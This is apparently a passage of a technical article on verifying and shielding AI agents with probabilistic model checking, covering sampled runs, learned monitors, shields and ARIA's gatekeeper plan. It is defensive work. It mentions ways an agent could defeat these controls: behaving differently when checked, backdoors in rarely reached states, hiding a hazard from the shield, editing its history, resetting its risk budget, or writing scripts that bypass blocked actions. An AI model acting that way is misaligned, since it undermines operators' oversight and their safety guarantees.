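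Gross ran each of the two language models three times on each of three tasks. In all 18 runs the first network was already optimal, including on the frozen lake. The tasks had at most 14,551 states. Their PRISM code is public, so it may have been in the language models' training data.

The failures show the value of checking more clearly. Six of the networks drove a taxi that had to complete two jobs, and all six completed both with probability 1. When Gross checked them on three jobs, four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The first check couldn't have revealed this difference, because it stopped once the second job was done.

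In another experiment, the taxi also had to avoid carrying a passenger when it had less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model was then given a list of the states where its network was wrong and edited the weights, which raised the share of optimal choices to 98.4%. However, the edited network met the requirement with probability 0. A check with Storm revealed the failure, and one more round of edits fixed it. The share of correct decisions is a poor guide to harm because a run may never reach most states, and one bad choice in a state that every run reaches can be enough to cause harm.

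For a policy-specific guarantee, deploying the written network has a practical advantage over deploying the language model. The network always returns the same output for a given input, and does so almost instantly, so checking it is quick and anyone can repeat the check.

### What the check requires

To build the chain, an outside party must be able to query the AI, whereas computing the all-scheduler bound requires only the MDP.

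The AI also has to be memoryless, and few agents are. Otherwise, the engineer has to include its memory in the state. If the AI counts steps, the program has to query it once for each combination of state and step. If the AI remembers everything, the program has to query it once for each history. With two possible outcomes for each action, there are about a million possible histories after 20 steps.

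The AI's answers must also be reproducible. If it answers *idle* when the program queries it but *quick* when it is running, the chain doesn't describe its actual behaviour. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds to prevent this. That may not be possible with cloud services. Gross notes that their outputs can vary even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. A more worrying case is an AI that can tell the check from real work and answers differently. The policy-specific check then certifies only how the AI behaves when checked, a problem the all-scheduler bound doesn't have.

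Every policy update requires a new check. If a developer replaces the idle agent with one that takes *quick* in Normal, the probability of harm within two steps rises from 0.0199 to 0.4, although the two agents differ in only one state. The prompt and the parser are also part of the policy, so rewording the prompt counts as an update.

Querying the model for its action in each state also takes time. Llama took about a second per state on the trading task, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake. At a second per state, checking a policy for the board game that Volk and colleagues use to teach Storm could take up to six hours. Computing the maximum over all schedulers for 1,000 steps of that game takes about a second. Fixing the policy reduces the number of states, but when the policy is a language model, checking it can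 take longer than bounding every policy at once.

Like the all-scheduler bound, the result is only as good as the model.

### Estimating harm from sampled runs

An engineer can simulate complete runs and count how many end in harm, which avoids querying every state. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes this approach, called statistical model checking, and a version for neural networks in which the network picks the actions while a program simulates the MDP.

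Suppose the idle agent causes harm in 20 of 1,000 simulated runs of two steps. The observed frequency is 0.02, but the true probability could be higher. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

0.02 + √(ln 20 / 2000) ≈ 0.059.

An operator who tolerates a 0.05 probability of harm couldn't accept the agent based on Hoeffding's inequality, but that inequality is crude for rare events. A better limit is the value of p at which 20 or fewer harmful runs out of 1,000 would happen only 5% of the time, which is about 0.029. With this limit, the same 1,000 runs are enough to accept the agent.

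If no run ends in harm, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Showing that the probability is below 0.01 takes 299 harmless runs.

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many states the MDP has, and sampling works even if the agent keeps notes, acts randomly or remembers everything. This makes it the most practical choice for a real language-model agent. But it gives a statistical bound instead of a proof. At 95% confidence, the upper limit it puts on the risk can be below the true risk up to one time in 20. If a developer tests 20 updates whose true risk is right at the threshold, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Sampling also tends to miss rare situations. If a backdoor is triggered in a state that one run in a million reaches, a few thousand runs will almost certainly miss it, whereas building the full chain includes a query about that state.

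### Learning a model of the agent from its traces

Sometimes the engineer can only watch the agent work. For this case, two recent systems build a Markov model from the agent's observed behavior and run a model checker on it.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reduces each observed run to a sequence of abstract states, such as "stove on, agent out of the kitchen", and counts how often one state follows another. The frequencies give a Markov chain that describes the agent and its surroundings together. While the agent runs, a monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. When the monitor warned household agents in their prompts, the share of unsafe runs fell from 40.6% to 14.1%, but task completion also fell, from 59.4% to 47.7%.

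The probabilities behind those interventions are rough estimates. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that estimating the probability of a violation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 traces in their driving scenarios. They used 30 because they wanted to see whether the warnings would be useful, not to certify anything. On safe driving runs, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but raised a false alarm on every run at 0.7.

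A second source of error is the chain's assumption that the agent has no memory, which more traces would not correct. Suppose an agent on the server takes *stage* first and then, if the server is still in Normal, takes *quick*. It causes harm within two steps with probability 0.7. On average, two thirds of its choices in Normal are *stage* and one third are *quick*, so a chain learned from its traces mixes them in that proportion on every visit. That chain gives a probability of 0.511, however much data is used. No chain learned this way could give more than 0.5125, the highest value for any memoryless scheduler. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error. Simulating the agent's complete runs would give the right probability.

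*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns an MDP instead of a chain. It logs an agent's tool calls, updates the model's probabilities after each one and has Storm recheck the model while the agent is running. It is a proof of concept, with a program-repair agent as its example, and developers have to define the states by hand. The Pmax that Storm reports for this model is easy to misread, because it is a maximum over only the actions that the agent has already tried. If an agent has only ever idled on the server, the learned MDP has no other action, and its Pmax(2) is about 0.0199 instead of 0.7. Koohestani says that this kind of monitoring can't prove anything about paths that nobody has observed.

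Such work is still rare. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* classifies 38 studies and finds a probabilistic foundation in only one, ProbGuard. It mentions AgentGuard as the only other case of probabilistic model checking applied to agents' plans. The true number is a little higher because the survey's list omits the frozen-lake experiments and work that appeared after its search ended in May 2026.

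A later paper, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), computes upper limits on the probability that an agent breaks a security rule when the detectors enforcing the rule are unreliable. The method needs no model of how the agent behaves. If two detectors each miss personal data one time in a hundred, both miss it one time in 10,000 when their errors are independent, but one time in a hundred when they fail on the same inputs. The computed limits hold however the detectors' errors are correlated.

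## Can limiting the AI's actions make the bound useful?

An operator can lower Pmax(k) by removing dangerous actions, without learning anything about the AI. If the server blocks *stage*, no scheduler can use that action. The engineer then deletes it from the MDP and repeats the backward induction to get a new bound, which covers every AI that works under the restriction.

| Actions removed | Pmax(2) | Pmax(10) | Pmin(100) | Best chance of finishing the update |
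|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7 | 0.9988 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *stage* | 0.406 | 0.452 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *quick* | 0.505 | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0 |
| both | 0.0199 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 0 |

Every scheduler of the restricted model is also a scheduler of the original, so removing actions can never raise Pmax(k) or lower Pmin(k). Removing both actions leaves only one scheduler, so the bound is exact. But that scheduler never installs the update, because only *quick* leads to Done. Over 100 steps, it is also more dangerous than taking *quick* immediately.

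Sometimes the operator can make an action safer instead of removing it. Suppose the server first tests each update on a copy of itself, and this lowers the failure rate of *quick* from 0.4 to 0.02. Then, with *stage* removed, Pmax(2) is 0.0298, and an agent can finish the job with probability 0.98.

### Shields

If an action is dangerous only in some situations, a shield can restrict it case by case, which is less crude than removing it everywhere. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice to carry out. A *post-shield* replaces the agent's proposed action if necessary. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from.

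The original shields come from work on systems without chance, and they block every action after which harm might become unavoidable. When the limit on the probability of harm is zero and some policy can meet it, they keep every agent safe and never interfere with an agent that was already safe. But if nearly every action carries a tiny risk, they block almost all actions.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) proposed a more tolerant rule, the δ-shield, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. For each action, a model checker computes the lowest probability of harm the agent can still reach after taking it. The shield allows an action if δ times this probability is no more than the probability for the safest action. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has at least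 one action available.

On the server without a time limit, the values are 0.4 for *quick*, 0.406 for *idle* and 0.7 for *stage*. A δ-shield with δ = 0.9 allows values up to about 0.444, so it blocks *stage* and allows the other two. An agent that idles forever follows this rule at every step, yet it is certain to cause harm eventually. The shield allows this because each idle step raises the lowest achievable risk by only 0.006, and the shield does not add up the increases.

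### Rules that look a few steps ahead

Brorholt and colleagues use a rule that looks h steps ahead and has a fixed risk threshold θ. It allows an action if later choices can keep the probability of harm within those h steps at or below θ. If no action meets the threshold, it allows every action whose risk is within a small margin κ of the safest action's.

A few lines of Python implement the rule, using the dictionary `mdp` from the certificate checker. The first function computes Pmax or Pmin for a model with some actions blocked, and the second builds the shield.

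```python
def value(k, pick, allowed=lambda s, a: True):
    v = {s: int(s == "Harm") for s in mdp}
    for _ in range(k):
        v = {s: 1 if s == "Harm" else
                pick(sum(q * v[t] for t, q in out.items())
                     for a, out in mdp[s].items() if allowed(s, a))
             for s in mdp}
    return v

def look_ahead(h, theta=0.05, kappa=0.01):
    best = value(h - 1, min)
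    risk = lambda s, a: sum(q * best[t] for t, q in mdp[s][a].items())
    safest = {s: min(risk(s, a) for a in mdp[s]) for s in mdp}
    limit = {s: theta if safest[s] <= theta else safest[s] + kappa
             for s in mdp}
    return lambda s, a: risk(s, a) <= limit[s]
```

The call `value(10, max, look_ahead(2))["Normal"]` returns the highest probability of harm within ten steps that any agent can reach when a two-step shield limits its actions. The table gives the results for a threshold of 0.05.

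| Look-ahead | Allowed in Normal | Pmax(10) | Pmax(100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | *idle*, *stage* | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 2 steps | *idle* | 0.096 | 0.634 |
| 10 steps | *idle* | 0.096 | 0.634 |
| 100 steps | *idle*, *quick* | 0.452 | 0.778 |

With a look-ahead of one step, the shield allows *stage*, because the harm comes one step after the look-ahead ends. With two steps, it allows only *idle*, whose value is 0.01. Even so, the probability of harm over ten steps is 0.096, almost twice the threshold, because the rule applies the threshold anew at each step. The value of 0.01 also understates the risk of idling for two steps, which is 0.0199, because the calculation assumes that the agent will stage on the second step even though the shield blocks *stage*.

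A longer look-ahead doesn't solve the problem. Over 100 steps, no action in Normal has a risk below 0.05, so the shield allows the safest action, *quick* at 0.4, and the one close to it, *idle* at 0.406. This leaves the server model without *stage*, and the worst scheduler in that model causes harm with probability 0.778.

Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores past risk, and one of their experiments shows that a shield with a short look-ahead can fail to keep an agent safe. In a model called crossroads, an agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The riskier road gives more reward. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent took the riskier road and ended up in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as an agent without a shield. With a look-ahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and never reached an unsafe state,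 but its average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

An engineer can catch all these failures before deployment by computing Pmax(k) for the shielded model, as the Python code does. The bound is this recomputed maximum, not the threshold set in a local rule.

### How much does a safe shield have to block?

Suppose the operator accepts up to a 0.6 probability of harm within two steps. The maximum in the full server model is 0.7, so the shield has to block some actions, but the operator can choose which.

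| What the shield blocks | Pmax(2) behind the shield |
|---|---|
| *stage*, always | 0.406 |
| *quick*, always | 0.505 |
| *quick* on the last step | 0.505 |
| *quick* right after *stage* | 0.505 |

All four shields meet the limit. The last one interferes least because it rules out only one combination of actions, but it has to store the agent's earlier actions.

A shield without memory gives each state a fixed set of allowed actions. In controller design, such an assignment is called a *permissive controller* if every scheduler that stays within the sets meets the requirement. For the limit of 0.6, {*idle*, *quick*} and {*idle*, *stage*} each qualify as the allowed set in Normal, but their union doesn't. Heck and colleagues note that finding the best permissive controller according to an overall score is NP-hard.

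Their example shows why memory matters. An agent passes three hazards in a row. At each of the first two, it can take a safe action or a risky one that causes harm with probability 0.1. The third hazard causes harm with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. If the limit is 0.2, the agent can take one risky action, for a total harm probability of 0.19, but not two, which would raise it to 0.271. So the risky action at the second hazard is acceptable only if the agent took the safe action at the first. A shield without memory has to forbid the risky action at one of the two hazards, whatever the agent does at the other.

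### No shield is both safe and maximally permissive

An ideal shield would keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states and no loops in which no shield does both.

In a concrete version of the paper's example, a fair coin sends the agent to server A or server B. The agent can then leave that server alone or wipe it, and wiping it counts as harm. The limit is 0.5.

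| Policy | On server A | On server B | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wipe | leave alone | 0.5 |
| 2 | leave alone | wipe | 0.5 |
| 3 | wipe | wipe | 1 |

Policies 1 and 2 are within the limit, so a shield that never interferes with safe policies has to let policy 1 wipe A and policy 2 wipe B. When an agent with policy 3 proposes to wipe A, the shield receives the same input as it would from policy 1, so it has to allow the action. It also has to let the agent wipe B, because the input there is the same as from policy 2. Policy 3 therefore passes through the shield unchanged and causes harm with probability 1.

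The probability of harm depends on what the agent would do in every possible run, but a shield observes only one run. To distinguish policy 1 from policy 3, someone would have to check what the agent would have done on the server it didn't visit, which is the kind of policy-specific check the operator wanted to avoid.

### Choosing which guarantee to give up

Heck and colleagues describe two shields that make opposite assumptions about the runs they can't observe.

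The *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere else. When a choice raises the lowest achievable probability of harm, the shield multiplies the increase by the probability of having reached that point and adds the result to a total. It allows risky choices until the total would exceed the limit minus the lowest possible probability of harm at the start. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one. In the coin example, wiping a server adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, exactly the maximum allowed, whichever server the agent is on, so the shield allows Policy 3.

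The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent acts as harmfully as possible everywhere else. The agent earns credit for choices that lower the highest achievable probability of harm, and it may take risks only once it has enough credit. This keeps every policy within the limit, but in the coin example it blocks wiping on both servers, so it interferes with policies 1 and 2 as well.

With the three hazards and a limit of 0.2, suppose the agent tosses a coin at the first hazard to choose between the safe and the risky action. The optimistic shield charges 0.045 against a budget of 0.1 and allows this. The pessimistic shield requires a credit of 0.071, of which the agent has earned only 0.0405, so it imposes the safe action. (Both calculations use the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, so a shield for an agent that randomizes needs access to them.)

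A better compromise is a *saturated* shield, which is safe and can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. In the coin example, one saturated shield lets agents wipe A but not B, and another lets them wipe B but not A. A third lets them wipe each server with probability at most one half. Saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many of them, and somebody has to decide which safe policies to give up.

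Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, but they can approach one step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of situations and the choices an agent made in them. The program adds each choice to the shield and computes the highest probability of harm over all policies the enlarged shield allows. If the result exceeds the limit, the program removes the choice. The shield left after each step therefore meets the limit for every policy it allows. The order of the log matters because accepting some choices early can cause the program to reject later ones.

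The program can also build the shield while the agent works, as long as it changes the shield only between episodes. Changing it during an episode would bring back the problem with the coin. The program would add permission to wipe A in a run that leads to A and permission to wipe B in a run that leads to B, so an agent with policy 3 would cause harm every time.

### What the shields did in tests

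Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a small corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task, with between 15 and about 87,000 states. For each task they used an agent that ignored safety ("greedy"), an agent trained to prefer safe choices ("timid") and an agent that chose at random. The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

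| Task and agent | Harm without a shield | Limit | Only safest actions | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.479 | 0.05 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% |
| Smaller drone task, greedy | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |
| Smaller drone task, timid | 0.014 | 0.2 | 0; 55% | 0.014; 100% | 0.011; 86% |

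The additive δ-shield compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio. In many tests, it either had no effect or behaved like the shield that allows only the safest actions. In the power-management task, it left the greedy agent's probability of harm at 0.479, almost ten times the limit. The original δ-shield, which uses the ratio, allowed no risky choice in any task because the safest policy's risk was always zero, which makes the ratio infinite for any positive risk. The pessimistic shield was no more permissive in practice than the original, and the optimistic one blocked only a few choices.

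With shields built from a log, the risk of the greedy agents in the table came close to the limit but never exceeded it. The timid drone agent shows how the impossibility theorem limits shields in practice. Its risk without a shield was 0.014, far below the limit of 0.2, so an operator who knew its policy would not have needed a shield. But the shield has to be safe for every policy, so it still overruled about one in seven of the agent's choices.

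Shields without memory were often much stricter than shields with memory. For the greedy drone agent, a shield without memory allowed only 24% of choices, compared with 66% for one with memory. Memory made little difference in the power-management task.

The shields were fast enough. Even the slowest, which the program updates between episodes, answered about 700 queries per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most cases, 40,000 construction steps made the shield nearly as permissive as it ever became. But a random agent in the smaller drone task gained nothing, probably because it seldom repeated a history that the shield had already learned to allow.

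### Keeping a risk budget in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee an overall bound by adding a number to the state. The number, which they call a safety level, is the highest probability of harm that the agent may still incur from that point on. It starts at the operator's limit p. With each action, the agent also announces a level for every possible next state, and the shield enforces two rules:

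- The average of the next levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must be no higher than the current level.
- No level may be lower than the lowest achievable probability of harm in its state.

A harm state must therefore have level 1. Whatever the agent does, the level never rises on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most p. This is the same supermartingale argument used for certificates, except that the agent builds the certificate as it goes.

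The method has no time limit, but an engineer can add one by including a clock in the state. Suppose the server's operator limits the probability of harm to 0.41 over three steps, and the agent starts by idling. The level x for Normal after the first step must satisfy 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · x ≤ 0.41, so x can be at most about 0.404.

| Steps left | Level in Normal | *quick* | *stage* |
|---|---|---|---|
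| 3 | 0.41 | allowed | blocked |
| 2, after idling once | 0.404 | allowed | blocked |
| 1, after idling twice | 0.398 | blocked | allowed |

Idling twice uses up so much of the budget that *quick*, with its risk of 0.4, is no longer affordable. A look-ahead rule would treat all three visits to Normal separately and miss this. (The shield allows *stage* on the last step only because the resulting harm falls outside the horizon.)

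In the coin example, the agent has to divide its level of 0.5 before the coin lands. It can assign level 1 to server A and 0 to server B, which lets it wipe A, or reverse the levels, which lets it wipe B. Policies 1 and 2 can each run unchanged, but policy 3 can't. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which is about shields that receive only the agent's choices of action. Here the agent also has to commit to a plan for its risk. The agent doesn't have to be honest about the plan, because the shield enforces it.

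Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy in the enlarged model is also the best among all policies within the limit, provided that the program has the exact values of the lowest achievable probabilities of harm. If it has only close upper bounds on them, the limit still holds and the loss of reward is small, as long as some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

The tests covered a media-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states even with the coins left out. The shielded agents stayed within limits ranging from 0.001 to 0.05 throughout training and afterwards. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard methods for teaching an agent to respect a safety constraint, seemed to learn the constraint, but neither learned to earn a high reward in every task.

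The shielded agent learned more slowly because it had to learn how to distribute risk as well as how to act. In most tasks the delay was slight. In two, lava made the direct route to the goal too risky. An unshielded agent learned that route almost immediately, while the shielded one needed much longer to find a safe way around. A language-model agent doesn't normally output risk levels, so the software around it would have to choose them, and that software might divide the risk budget in a way that blocks a safe plan.

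### Shields from learned models

All these guarantees require known transition probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues instead build shields from interval MDPs, which they learn from data while the agent trains. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a *robust* shield blocks the action and an *optimistic* one allows it. (This shield is optimistic about the model, while Heck and colleagues' shield is optimistic about the agent.) By default, the program updates the model and the shield after every 1,000 episodes.

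At first, the ranges are wide, so a robust shield blocks nearly everything, and the agent may never collect the data that would narrow them. Brorholt and colleagues get around this by letting the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. In two of the five test environments, agents without this freedom missed better routes. But nothing limits the risk of those steps, so the method is suitable for a simulator or a setting where mistakes are tolerable, and not for learning on a server that matters.

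Each of 21 configurations was repeated 100 times. The clearest trade-off appeared in a task called gravity, where an agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in.

| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| learned, 6-step look-ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| learned, 50-step look-ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| learned, 100-step look-ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
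| learned, 200-step look-ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The last shield follows the same rule as the learned one with a 100-step look-ahead and uses the true probabilities. The two are about equally safe, but the agent earns more than twice as much reward with the last shield. Much of the reward that seems to be lost to safety in this task is therefore lost because the learned model is inaccurate. Update frequency also affects both reward and safety. With an update every 250 episodes, the final agent was never unsafe but had a negative average reward, while with one every 2,000 episodes it averaged 12.92 and was unsafe 8.2% of the time.

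A more cautious shield was not always safer. In a collision-avoidance task for aircraft, the final policies were unsafe in about 8% of episodes, despite the threshold of 5%. The shield rarely found an action that met the threshold, so it mostly chose the least risky ones. It also favored familiar routes, because frequently visited states had narrower ranges and so looked safer relative to the alternatives than they would have if all had been explored equally.

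Combining the two lines of work can give a guarantee. If the ranges contain the true probabilities with a known confidence, Heck and colleagues' construction could use the worst case within those ranges, and the limit would hold with the same confidence.

### Safety, usefulness and what remains to trust

Restricting an agent can make it more useful. In Jansen and colleagues' tests on Pac-Man and warehouse robots, shielded agents performed better than unshielded ones and needed far fewer training episodes. An agent that keeps dying early in the game learns little about the rest of it. This benefit depends on the task having a safe way to succeed. The example server has none, because the only action that finishes the update fails 40% of the time. A shield can't change that rate, so the operator has to improve the action itself.

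A sound shield replaces trust in the AI with trust in several other things. The model must be right about the actions the shield allows, including their indirect uses. Blocking *quick* achieves nothing if the agent can write a script that does the same installation and the model treats writing scripts as harmless.

The shield also has to have accurate information about the true state. If its only information about an open hole comes from the agent's report, the agent can hide the hole. Shields with memory also depend on a record of the past, so the agent must not be able to edit that record or reset the risk budget.

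Engineers need to check the replacement action as carefully as the blocked one. On the server the natural replacement is *idle*, which is nearly harmless for a step or two but not for 100. Every action also has to go through the shield, on every machine and in every copy of the agent. None of these conditions is about the AI's goals or training, and engineers have experience checking most of them. They can also keep the shield when they replace the AI.

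### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA originally planned to develop safeguards of this kind for systems such as electricity grids. David Dalrymple described the plan in the first version of the programme thesis in 2024, which Ammann later rewrote. He called the safeguard a gatekeeper. AI models would help experts write the world model and the safety specification, and people would review every change. Other AI models would train a controller and search for a proof that its probability of unsafe behavior stayed below a limit under all plausible starting conditions. A small verified program would check the proof before anyone deployed the controller.

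The plan listed probabilistic shields as one way to train such controllers, but expressed doubt that a single method could be sound, fast enough for real time and usable in training on complicated models. Another option was to check each action before it is taken. A verifier must prove that, after the action, a backup controller could very likely still bring the system to safety. If the verifier can't prove this in time, the backup takes over, relying on the proof from the previous step. As in other look-ahead rules, "very likely" needs care because small risks add up over many steps.

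ARIA dropped much of this plan as AI improved faster than it had expected. It stopped looking for a team to develop the specialized AI models because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon anyway, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the tools for writing models and checking proofs. Ammann writes in the 2026 thesis that international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely to come in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

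ARIA also canceled a planned call for projects on physical systems. It had hoped to show that deploying AI behind a gatekeeper was much less risky than offering open access to a general-purpose chatbot, but concluded that developers were making high-risk AI openly available regardless. Ammann's programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects include work on containing AI agents.

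The 2026 thesis still mentions a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup as a possible application. According to the thesis, AI will probably do most of the proof search, leaving people to audit the specifications and assumptions the proofs depend on.
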